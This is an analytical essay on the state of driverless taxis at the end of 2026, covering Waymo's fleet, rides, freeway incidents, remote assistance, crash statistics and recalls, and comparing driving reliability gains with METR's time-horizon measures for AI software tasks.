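Cruise's software caused its car to drag a pedestrian, but the company's conduct probably did more to lose it the permit. The DMV knew within a day that the car had hit the pedestrian. It suspended the permit only three weeks later, when it had also concluded that Cruise had misled it. Honesty might not have prevented a suspension, since the DMV also judged the cars unsafe, but it would have made a short one more likely.

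When GM gave up fourteen months after the crash, California still allowed Cruise to test with safety drivers, and Cruise had resumed testing in Arizona, so the permit doesn't explain the decision. GM could have paid to rebuild the service, as Alphabet has kept paying for Waymo, but GM was less able to afford the wait. Quartz's *General Motors Company (GM) reports earnings* put Cruise's adjusted loss for 2024 at $1.7 billion, about 12% of what GM earned in North America. The loss at Other Bets in the third quarter of 2026 was about 5% of Alphabet's operating income.

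GM also faced a competitor whose cars worked better. Waymo operated on the same streets under the same two agencies, and it opened its San Francisco service to everyone in June 2024, eight months after Cruise lost its permits.

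## What robotaxis do by themselves at the end of 2026

Waymo outlasted Cruise and Argo and now offers driverless rides in 15 American metropolitan areas. Published counts range from 13 to 15, partly because San Francisco and San Jose can count as one area or two. Waymo's fleet grew from about 3,000 driverless vehicles in February 2026 to 4,488 by November. The November figure is more reliable than most in this industry because it comes from a recall of every driverless vehicle Waymo had (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*).

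The fleet is spread very unevenly. Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*, passed on a breakdown that Bloomberg put together at the start of September:

| Area | Cars | Square miles served |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco Bay Area | Over 1,200 | Over 330 |
| Los Angeles | Over 900 | Over 120 |
| Phoenix | Over 500 | 350 |
| Austin | Over 300 | 150 |
| Atlanta | Over 200 | Over 100 |
| Miami | Over 200 | 100 |
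| Nashville | Over 100 | 60 |
| Dallas | 100 | 50 |
| Orlando | Over 50 | 60 |
| Houston | Over 50 | 50 |
| San Antonio, Denver, San Diego and Tampa | Dozens in each | 50 to just over 60 in each |

More than half of the cars were in California. Eight of the areas covered about 60 square miles or less each, and all the areas together covered about 1,600. In *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*, Lambert (2026) reported a further expansion in October. The new total is roughly 2% of the country's urban land and about 0.05% of all its land.

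### Growth since 2020

Before the pandemic, Waymo was giving 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week around Phoenix, at least 90% of them with a safety driver. The journalist Claire Yubin Oh reported that weekly paid rides grew from 50,000 in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026. Fortune (2024) reported that ridership had doubled by August 2024, and Newsio's *Waymo crosses 450,000 weekly paid rides* (2025) gave Waymo's figure for April 2025.

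| Date | Rides a week | Metropolitan areas |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 1,000 to 2,000, mostly with safety drivers | 1 |
| May 2024 | 50,000 | 3 |
| August 2024 | 100,000 | 3 |
| April 2025 | 250,000 | 4 |
| February 2026 | Over 400,000 | 6 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 | 10 |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" | 15 |

Waymo's weekly rides grew fivefold in the eleven months to April 2025 and doubled in the next eleven. Waymo has not published a higher number since March 2026. FutureSearch, an AI forecasting service, points out that Alphabet left the weekly figure out of two earnings calls in a row, and that a spokesperson was still citing "over half a million" on 17 November.

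The service has probably grown more than that phrase suggests. FutureSearch estimates that Waymo drove 6 million driverless miles a week in late November, about 50% more than in the second quarter, and that it gives 550,000 to 700,000 paid rides a week. A figure in that range is consistent with data from California's regulator, from which Hubbard calculated that Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in the state in September. If its cars elsewhere were equally busy, the national total would be about 650,000, but cars in newer areas probably carry fewer people.

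Even the top of that range is well short of Waymo's own forecast. In December 2025, Waymo (2025) wrote that it was on a path to a million rides a week by the end of 2026. With less than a month to go, the company with the most experience of driverless cars will almost certainly miss a forecast it made just a year ago. Its annual rides more than tripled in 2025, to 15 million (Waymo, 2026), but the total for 2026 will probably be 25 to 30 million, no more than double.

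Waymo reports over 270 million driverless miles by the end of June 2026 in its five longest-running areas apart from Miami. At 4 to 6 million miles a week since then, the total should have reached 360 to 400 million by early December. Americans drive more than 3 trillion miles a year, so Waymo's cars still account for only about one mile in 10,000.

### Tesla, Zoox and the Chinese companies

Tesla's progress is harder to measure. Some of its taxis in Austin now run with no monitor on board, but the total of 10 million miles reported for its taxis in December may include miles with a monitor or driver in the car. Even if all those miles were driverless, Tesla's total would be about 3% of Waymo's.

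In California, a company needs a deployment permit from the DMV to offer driverless rides as a regular service. According to a California State Assembly paper with figures up to November 2025, Waymo was the only self-driving company with this permit. Six companies could test without a driver, and 36 could test with one, down from a peak of 58. So most of the companies that once tested in the state either have given up or are still some way from a product.

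Zoox, which Amazon owns, has built the vehicle that most resembles what Ford promised for 2021. In August 2024 only Zoox employees could ride in it, according to Fortune, but it was carrying the public by the end of 2025. Such a vehicle was evidently possible about four years later than Ford had promised, though Ford had also promised to build it in high volume.

Only the Chinese companies together operate on a scale comparable to Waymo's. Baidu alone reported more than 250,000 driverless rides a week at the end of October 2025, which was Waymo's level six months earlier. This matters for judging the old forecasts because Baidu used different cars in different cities under different regulators, so Waymo's success is unlikely to depend on something peculiar to Phoenix or Google.

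### Maps, permits and storms

All of these services are Level 4. Waymo still prepares each new city separately with mapping and supervised testing, as AFP's *US robotaxi firm Waymo plans to launch in Germany* (2026) described for Munich. A passenger can't direct the car outside the mapped area, even onto an easy road.

The law can also limit where robotaxis drive. In August, CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) approved an updated passenger safety plan, which Waymo had submitted so it could serve a larger territory and use its new Ojai vehicle. The software may therefore already be able to handle some California streets outside the service area.

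Weather restricts the cars less than it did in 2019, when Waymo avoided rain, but severe conditions still stop them fairly often. FutureSearch reports that Waymo paused service on 23 November 2026 because of storms in the Bay Area and began gradually restarting it two days later. Waymo also acknowledged in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that on faster roads its cars might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane. Human drivers make that mistake too, but many taxi drivers presumably kept working through the November storms.

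### On and off the freeway

Waymo's operating limits have shrunk only on freeways. It began taking the public on them in San Francisco, Phoenix and Los Angeles on 12 November 2025. No other American robotaxi company had done this, according to Insurance Journal's *Waymo Launches Driverless Robotaxis on California, Arizona Freeways in First for US* (2025). A passenger near San Francisco's City Hall could now ride 45 miles down Route 101 to San Jose's airport, according to Police1.

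In April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved the cars' information about closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way. Waymo stopped using freeways the next day.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the company said that its software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone and sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Better sensors wouldn't fix the second problem, because a car can detect a row of cones correctly and still drive between them if its planning software ranks another danger higher.

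Waymo's new software slowed the car down whenever it detected a possible construction zone, and gave these zones a higher priority. Waymo also changed how it tracked planned closures, and part of the remedy was more human help, since remote assistants were allowed to do more if a car drove into a construction zone. According to the filing, Waymo began returning to freeways on 25 June, but Engadget's *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again* (2026) reported that public freeway rides resumed only from 29 July, beginning in Phoenix. Gizmodo quoted Waymo as saying that it was resuming across its whole area, "including areas with construction".

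The fix did not work. On 5 November, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to pass highway patrol cars that were deliberately slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Potter reported in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that the California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November, calling their operation there "an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then withdrew from freeways everywhere, including in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order didn't apply.

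Even before the ban, Waymo offered freeway rides in only five of its areas. *Waymo Recall Covers 4,488 Robotaxis, and the Freeway Fix Isn't Ready Yet* (Hale, 2026) reported that the company had no final fix on 28 November. Waymo continues to test on freeways with specialists behind the wheel. The DMV wants proof that the cars can reliably respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, and has set no date for a decision.

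Sergey Brin named construction zones as a weakness of Google's cars in 2012. Fourteen years later, Waymo drives through many of them on city streets, so the problem is much smaller, but roadworks are also common on freeways. The incidents also came in clusters, with five in Phoenix on one day and seven in the Bay Area on another. Cars running the same software can all make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas human drivers make mistakes more or less independently.

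Waymo probably loses customers when its cars can't use freeways. Rides in California averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, 9% below June, and jumped in September as freeway access returned. Hubbard thinks the freeway pause could explain the dip, but he also found that the average ride had grown longer before freeway access was fully restored, so other things were changing too.

### How often the cars need help

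Waymo's remote assistants only give advice, while Tesla's staff may also steer a stuck car. The companies wouldn't tell Senator Markey's office how often their cars need help, but California's regulator collects the number of times a Waymo car stops and gets help. Hubbard reports 161,824 of these stops over 33.3 million miles between July and September 2026, or one every 206 miles.

A Waymo car drives about 190 miles a day and stops for help about once a day. If stops are as likely with a passenger as without, a passenger on an average ride of 4.25 miles has about a 2% chance of experiencing one. Hubbard's rate of about 4 stops per 100 rides is higher because it includes stops made without a passenger, and nearly half of the miles had none.

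The count of stops probably leaves out a lot of the help the cars receive. At the California rate of one stop every 206 miles, 6 million miles a week would produce about 175 stops an hour across the country. Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty at any time in early 2026, so each would handle only two or three stops an hour, or fewer if Waymo has hired more since. Either the assistants also answer many requests from cars that are still moving, or Waymo keeps spare staff for bad days. Both seem likely, so the California rate should be read as a minimum.

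Still, it is far less than Cruise's cars seem to have needed. *The New York Times* reported in 2023 that Cruise's staff stepped in every two and a half to five miles. The two figures may measure different things, but that alone is unlikely to explain a gap of forty times or more.

The need for help shows no sign of falling yet. Waymo's cars needed help at the same rate per mile in the second and third quarters of 2026, so a fleet that drove twice as far would need about twice as much help. Two quarters is a short period, though, and the cars may have been driving in unfamiliar places as Waymo prepared to expand, which would hide an improvement.

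Remote help is also least useful at high speed. A car at 65 miles per hour travels about 290 metres in ten seconds, and a remote assistant may need longer than that to understand the scene. The assistant can guide a car out of a closed lane but usually can't act in time to stop it from entering.

When advice is not enough, someone has to go to the car. Waymo sends roadside crews, who can drive the car away manually because Waymo's cars still have steering wheels. Police officers and firefighters can do this too. Gig workers, passengers and passers-by deal with the smallest problems, such as an open door.

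### The San Francisco power cut

The San Francisco power cut that overwhelmed Waymo's remote assistants began on Saturday 20 December 2025, when a substation fire left about 130,000 customers without electricity. Normally only a few cars at a time request confirmation that a junction is safe to cross when its traffic lights are out, but this time cars all over the blacked-out area requested it at once. Some waited in the middle of junctions with their hazard lights flashing.

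A small staff shortage is enough to cause long waits. Suppose 20 assistants are free and each request takes two minutes, so together they can answer ten a minute. If nine requests arrive each minute, most cars wait only briefly. If 15 arrive, the queue grows by five a minute, and a car that joins it after an hour will wait half an hour. These numbers are invented, since Waymo hasn't published the real ones, but any service that relies on a limited number of people has a threshold like this.

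The city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, called Waymo's management and asked the company to take its cars off the streets. Waymo suspended the service that evening, directed the cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in groups. It reopened the next day. Elon Musk wrote that Tesla's robotaxis had been unaffected, but Tesla's cars in San Francisco had human drivers, who could check for traffic and proceed.

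Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was young, and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. It planned to give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. If that works, the cars were already able to cross. Waymo had chosen to have a person check their decision, and the checking failed when too many cars needed it at once. The average of one stop every 206 miles doesn't show how many cars might need help at the same time.

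### Whether the promise has been kept

Brooks treats events like the power cut as support for his view that a service with hidden helpers is not what the companies promised. His objection looks weaker now that there is a figure for Waymo. The software makes every steering and braking decision for about 200 miles between stops for help, and it usually does the driving even at those stops. It is still the driver, even though it occasionally gets guidance from a person.

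His objection applies more strongly to the promise of a private self-driving car. Someone who drove 12,000 miles a year in a car that needed help as often as Waymo's would have to wait for a stranger's advice more than once a week. The carmaker would have to keep staff on duty for as long as its customers owned their cars. Most owners would probably accept the waits if they could sleep on the way to work. No carmaker sells such a car yet, and it would still fall short of the one Musk described in 2016.

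Karpathy similarly complained in October 2025, before Waymo published its staffing, that companies hadn't really removed the person. Waymo has about one remote assistant on duty for every 43 cars, so it has removed nearly all of the people who would otherwise be driving, even after allowing for the crews who clean, charge and rescue the cars.

The figures better support his view of how much remains to be done. Since he spoke, Waymo has expanded from five metropolitan areas to 15, and has twice started and then stopped freeway rides. At one mile in 10,000, it is far from meeting his standard of making driving licences unnecessary. A San Francisco resident could perhaps manage without a licence by using robotaxis, but many already did so with buses and ordinary taxis.

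People who defend the old forecasts say that the predictions came true, but later than expected. That is a fair defense of anyone who predicted only that the public would be able to hail a driverless taxi, since people in Los Angeles can now do so.

Calling the forecasts of scale merely late is too generous, because it assumes they will eventually come true. Waymo's fleet is 7% of the size it would have reached with the 62,000 minivans of its 2018 order. If the fleet grows by about 60% a year, somewhat faster than it has recently, it will reach 62,000 in 2032. Growth could speed up. Herger (2026), in *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold*, describes preparations for another dozen American cities and ten foreign countries, and Oh mentions reports of a deal with Hyundai that could make the fleet 18 times as large. But the Hyundai order would be about the same size as the 2018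 order, and Waymo has just missed its own target for 2026.

Most of the debate has been about the remote assistants, but they now seem a fairly small part of the gap between these services and the original promise. Even if Waymo's cars drove just as well without them, a passenger still couldn't take one on the freeway or to a town that Waymo hasn't mapped.

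## The safety record and the failures that remain

Waymo's cars injure people far less often than human drivers do on the same streets. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes over those miles with police records of human crashes in the same places. The comparison excludes freeways and counts every crash, regardless of fault.

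| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Reduction | 95% range for the reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously hurt or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| An airbag goes off in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79 to 85% |

The ranges allow for chance in the number of Waymo's crashes but treat the human rates as exact. The range is widest for serious crashes because Waymo had only about three, where human drivers would have had about 58.

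Waymo has a stake in these results, but outsiders can check them because the crash reports come from a public database run by the regulator NHTSA. Waymo's researchers have also published the method in peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) applied it to 56.7 million miles and found the largest reduction in collisions between vehicles at junctions. The newer data show the same pattern, with 15 such injury crashes compared with the 404 that human drivers would have had.

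### Why the comparison has to match

Comparing Waymo's reported crashes with only the police-reported crashes of human drivers misleadingly makes Waymo look almost twice as dangerous. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers Waymo's record from 2021 to 2024 and was written for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American insurers fund. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes on public roads in about 50 million miles, or 7.4 per million. Human drivers in the same areas had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

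But Waymo had to report almost any contact, while people leave about half of all crashes unreported. The IIHS researchers therefore read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They kept 64 of the 372 crashes, including the doubtful cases. On that count, Waymo had 1.28 crashes per million miles, 68% below the human rate, with a 95% range of 60 to 75%. Its rate of crashes with non-fatal injuries was 81% below the human rate, with a range of 68 to 89%.

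The comparison with human drivers also depends on location. Waymo puts the human rate at 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix. Comparing its San Francisco cars with Phoenix drivers would shrink the apparent reduction in injury crashes from 90% to 66%.

Differences in method may explain most of a large disagreement about the human crash rate in San Francisco. Teoh and colleagues at IIHS put it at 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, about a fifth of Waymo's estimate. Waymo adds an estimate of unreported crashes, which raises its figure by a factor of about 1.5. It also gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most, whereas IIHS used the whole urban area, including its quieter parts. By the IIHS figures, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco, compared with 90% by Waymo's, and only 35% fewer police-reportable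 crashes overall. In Austin, Waymo's rate was 3% higher than the human one, though that result is based on two Waymo crashes.

A third possible mistake is to compare crashes with crashed vehicles. When two human drivers hit each other, there is one crash but two crashed vehicles. Americans have about 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, involving 3.3 vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its cars that crashes, so the fair comparison is with the 3.3 figure.

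### Empty cars, new cars and sober drivers

Some of the reduction in injuries comes from empty cars rather than better driving. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 had nobody inside to hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, examined the more serious crashes of driverless cars from all companies. Someone was hurt in 28% of them, compared with 66% of crashes involving human-driven cars. The share rose to 44% when the driverless car had a passenger, so empty cars account for about 42% of the gap. They explain much less of Waymo's overall advantage, because Waymo also has 82% fewer crashes that set off airbags, which deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

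*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles, which the reinsurer Swiss Re carried out with Waymo. According to the summary, Waymo had 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall. Waymo's cars are also newer than most, but compared with drivers of the latest cars, the reductions were still 86% and 90%. Liability claims depend partly on who was to blame, so they are useful alongside crash counts, which ignore blame.

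Average human crash rates include drivers who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A sober, attentive driver would crash less often, but nobody knows how many miles such people drive, so their crash rate can't be calculated. The average is a lower standard than a good driver's record, but it is probably the right comparison for a city deciding whether to allow robotaxis, since robotaxis would replace careful and careless drivers alike.

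In many of the remaining crashes, someone else hits the robotaxi. Waymo's front-to-rear injury crashes are down by only 48%, the smallest reduction of any common crash type. Jang found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times they were hit from behind.

### Whether anyone can make a claim about deaths

Fatal crashes are so rare that 271.3 million miles is barely enough to judge them. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 drivers involved in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles on ordinary streets in Waymo's areas, or one every 45 million miles. At that rate, Waymo's cars would have been in about six fatal crashes by June 2026. If they were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, these would be the chances of a lower count:

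| Fatal crashes involving Waymo's cars | Chance of that many or fewer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3% |
| 1 | 2% |
| 2 | 6% |
| 3 | 15% |

Researchers usually want this chance to be below 5%, so one fatal crash would support a claim that Waymo's cars are safer, but two would fall just short. Waymo's cars were involved in at least two in 2025. In San Francisco, a speeding car ran into stopped traffic that included an empty Waymo, and in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist hit the back of a Waymo before another vehicle struck him. Waymo's cars do not appear to have caused either death, but the human figure also counts crashes in which the driver was not at fault.

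An expectation of six is probably too high, which weakens the case further. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study were on streets with a speed limit of 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes, and slow crashes kill fewer people. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the national rate at only 1.1 to 1.4 per 100 million miles, and at that rate two deaths would be unremarkable. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to make a separate claim about deaths. It has probably driven about another 100 million miles since June, so it should soon be able to make one if fatal crashes stay this rare.

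### Tesla's missing miles

Nobody outside Tesla can calculate a comparable rate for its robotaxis, because companies have to report crashes to NHTSA but not mileage. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out that a crash count without mileage cannot show how common crashes are.

The few numbers Tesla has released prove little about safety. In July, the company announced that its robotaxis had driven 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026). Human drivers would average about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance, with roughly a one-in-five chance of having none. "Notable" is also not a category in the federal reports.

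The 10 million miles that Tesla reported in December are no firmer a basis for judging safety. Kothari, in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, noted that they might include tests from before the paid service began. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes the first two months of the Cybercab, a Tesla taxi with no steering wheel or pedals. Eight crashes would be a poor record over 100,000 miles but a good one over ten million, so the count can't be judged without the mileage.

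The crashes also differ in type. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* lists a September case in which a car in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 miles per hour and a passenger reportedly sought medical care. The available evidence doesn't show that Tesla's robotaxis are dangerous, but it is far from enough to show that they are as safe as Waymo's.

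### The death in Tempe

The best-documented fatal failure of self-driving software is the Uber crash that killed Elaine Herzberg in 2018 as she walked her bicycle across a dark road. The NTSB reported in 2019 that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the car hit her, which was enough time to stop.

Uber's software first labelled the pedestrian a vehicle, then switched between labels that included "other" and "bicycle". Each time the label changed, the software discarded the record of her earlier movement, so it kept failing to predict that she would cross in front of the car. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians away from crossings. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before impact but waited another second to brake, a delay Uber had added to prevent unnecessary emergency stops. Uber had also disabled the Volvo's own emergency braking during automated driving,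 and the safety driver was looking at her phone.

After the crash, Uber removed the delay, made the software keep an object's movement history when its label changed, left the Volvo's emergency braking on, and put a second person in each test car. The situation was unusual because the pedestrian had a bicycle and was not at a crossing, but ordinary engineering decisions allowed the software's misclassification to lead to a death.

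### Fixes that did not hold

Waymo's recent recalls were for less deadly failures, in most of which the cars had detected at least part of the problem. A recall is a formal admission of a safety defect. Waymo owns its cars, so it can carry out a recall by changing their software or the conditions they drive in.

| Filed | Cars | What they did | What Waymo changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Moved off while a school bus was still stopped for children | Software | NHTSA is checking whether it worked |
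| May 2026 | 3,791 | Slowed but did not stop for flooded lanes on faster roads | Tighter operating limits | Waymo was still working on a final fix in May |
| July 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | Software and better tracking of closures | Cars entered closed lanes again |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Entered closed freeway lanes | No freeway driving | No final fix |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | Software | In place before the filing |

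The school bus failure shows how an improvement in one part of the software can cause a dangerous mistake in another. American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and stay stopped until the lights go off. Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from getting in the way of buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The software then treated some cars that had stopped correctly as blocking the bus, and drove them on to get out of its way.

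*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) records that NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October. Waymo updated every affected car by 17 November with software that prioritised staying stopped. The company knew of 12 traffic citations for driving around stopped school buses, and of no collisions. Austin's school district listed 19 cases in a letter, which NHTSA forwarded to Waymo, and asked the company to keep its cars off the roads when children were travelling to and from school.

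The problem continued after the fix. The NTSB is investigating incidents with Austin school buses about two months later, on 12 and 14 January 2026. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported in November that NHTSA had begun a new inquiry into 2,895 cars. Most of the incidents reported to NHTSA came after Waymo had finished installing the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

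On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car on a road with a 40-mile-per-hour limit detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down, but still drove in. According to NHTSA, Waymo began using weather controls and map changes that day to keep its cars away from fast roads that were likely to flood. This reduced the danger immediately by restricting where and when the cars could drive, but it did not make them better at judging whether water was safe to cross.

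The failures with police are closer to the complaints San Francisco's firefighters had made about robotaxis getting in their way. Rivers reported that a Waymo briefly drove onto the shoulder of a freeway in November when it tried to pass highway patrol cars. *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways* (Sinkewicz, 2026) described a separate recall for junctions where a person directs traffic by hand. A robotaxi can do harm without a collision by delaying an ambulance or a fire engine, and crash rates may not reflect that harm. They also don't include the hours-long traffic jams across the north of San Francisco on 4 July 2026, which Brooks blames on Waymo.

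NHTSA's notice of its investigation into the Santa Monica collision mentions other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby, all of which might have led an attentive driver to slow down in advance.

### Safer on average

Waymo's low crash rate and its repeated recalls are compatible, because a crash rate averages over every kind of situation:

crash rate = sum over situations of (how often each arises per mile × the chance of a crash when it does).

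People cause many crashes in common situations by speeding, looking away or misjudging a gap at a junction. Software that avoids most of these crashes can greatly reduce the total even if it nearly always fails in some rare situation.

Rivers reported eight incidents involving closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, none of which hurt anyone. Waymo drove roughly 30 million miles in that time. If all eleven had caused an injury, they would have added about 0.37 injury crashes per million miles to Waymo's rate of 0.67, and the total would still have been more than 70% below the human rate on city streets. Waymo's average could therefore look excellent even if its cars were unsafe near road crews.

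Waymo has not published how often its cars fail per closed lane or per stopped school bus, and those rates are needed to judge the cars in these situations. People also pass school buses illegally. Waymo's safety board looked at how often they do before it approved the recall, but the company left the figures out of its filing. The evidence therefore doesn't establish that Waymo's cars are worse than the average driver around school buses. It does show that the cars made mistakes a competent, attentive driver would easily avoid, and repeated them after a fix.

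This changes the argument that reliability comes slowly in every field. Waymo's injury rate is 5.6 times lower than the human rate, or about three-quarters of a nine better. The IIHS data suggest that Waymo was already ahead of human drivers by 2024, when it served only a few cities. A slow climb to human reliability may explain why driverless taxis arrived late, but not, by itself, why they are still scarce. Karpathy's rule also treats reliability as a single number, whereas Waymo has had to work on school buses, floods and roadworks separately, so the remaining work is harder to forecast than a count of nines suggests.

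People who think the delay was particular to driving can point to California's freeway ban, which followed incidents that injured nobody. Being safer than the average driver was not enough to keep Waymo on the freeway, and few office tasks are held to such a strict standard. But the recalls are some evidence against the idea that seeing and reacting were the main difficulty. Waymo's cars do best in split-second conflicts at junctions, where those skills matter most. They have had more trouble deciding whether to wait for a bus or get out of its way, which takes little dexterity and leaves plenty of time to think.

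## Whether other AI tasks show the same slow gains in reliability

If self-driving cars improved slowly because reliability improves slowly in all AI tasks, AI systems that write programs or solve maths problems should be improving at about the same pace. If driving is a special case, they should be improving faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do, has developed a measure that can be used to compare driving with programming, called the *time horizon*. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled person would need, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

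Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They timed people with relevant expertise on software and research tasks, gave AI models the same tasks, and worked out the task length at which each model would succeed half the time. This length, called the model's time horizon, doubled about every seven months for the best models from 2019 to early 2025. In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* extended the comparison to other kinds of task, including driving.

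### From miles to minutes

Driving doesn't come as a list of separate tasks, so METR needed a different method to measure it. It used the Tesla FSD Tracker, a website that combines surveys of Tesla owners with records from two apps, and took the average distance between *disengagements*, when the driver takes over. METR converted miles to minutes by assuming speeds of 30 miles per hour in cities and 60 on highways. An hour without a disengagement counted as success at an hour-long task. METR weighted city and highway driving equally and left out software versions with few recorded miles.

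The average time between failures is longer than the 50% horizon. If failures come at a constant rate and are *k* minutes apart on average, the chance of driving *t* minutes without one is exp(−*t*/*k*). That chance falls to one half when

*t* = *k* × ln 2 ≈ 0.69 × *k*.

A car that averaged 120 city miles between disengagements would go four hours between them, so its 50% horizon would be about 2 hours 46 minutes.

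By this method, the horizon of Tesla's driver assistance doubled about every 20 months, while horizons in programming, science questions and maths contests doubled every two to six months. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) gives METR's newest doubling time for software, about 3.6 months in November 2026, with the best public models reaching a horizon of 27 hours.

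These rates can be converted into nines of reliability. If the failure rate is constant throughout a task, doubling a system's horizon halves its failures per minute. Each additional nine requires a tenfold cut in failures, which takes about 3.3 doublings (2^3.3 ≈ 10).

| Task | Doubling time | Time to gain a nine |
|---|---|---|
| Software and reasoning tests, 2025 | 2 to 6 months | 7 to 20 months |
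| METR's software tasks, November 2026 | 3.6 months | 1 year |
| Tesla's driver assistance, 2025 | 20 months | 5½ years |

On these figures, reliability improves more than five times as fast in software as in driving, which is evidence against the claim that it comes slowly in every field. METR also found no kind of task in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, which partly supports Karpathy's march of nines. Each nine seems to take roughly the same time within a field, but that time differs greatly between fields.

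Karpathy estimates that Tesla gained two or three nines of reliability in five years, about three times the pace METR estimates. The two estimates cover different years and probably different kinds of failure. If Karpathy's is closer to the truth, software is improving about twice as fast as driving did, a much smaller difference than METR's implies.

### What counts as a failure in a car

METR acknowledged that Waymo was probably far ahead of Tesla, but Waymo didn't publish the data needed to calculate a trend. The figure of 0.6 doublings a year therefore describes only Tesla's Level 2 software. METR also noted that owners might use the software only where they know it works, which would make its horizon look too long. If they try harder routes as the software improves, the trend will also look too slow.

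The definition of failure matters even more. Waymo's cars in California stop for remote help about once every 206 miles, which gives a 50% horizon of just under five hours by METR's conversion. But up to 2024, Waymo's cars had a crash worth reporting to the police about once every 780,000 miles, which gives a horizon nearly 4,000 times as long, or about two years of non-stop driving. Comparing a car's horizon with a programmer's therefore requires deciding which mistakes are equivalent, although growth rates are less sensitive to this choice.

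The driving data also came from public roads, whereas every other kind of task in METR's comparison came from a *benchmark*, a fixed set of test problems. Researchers choose benchmark tasks partly because they are cheap to run and score, which also makes them good material for training. METR expects benchmarks to be easier than real work and doesn't know whether AI is also improving more slowly at real work. Progress in driving might therefore look slow because driving is physical, because a mistake can kill, or just because METR measured it in real use.

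### How firm the software trend is

The software trend also has problems, but they seem too small to remove a fivefold difference. When METR expanded its collection from 170 tasks to 228 for *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks expected to take eight hours or more, and had estimated the times for the rest.

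ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, recalculated METR's trend with the uncertainty in the human times included. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, since a consistent error in timing people could make them 2.3 times too long or too short. Such an error doesn't change the growth rate if it affects all the models equally, but one that grows with the difficulty of the task would. METR might have introduced that kind of error if it gave the hardest tasks to its strongest testers.

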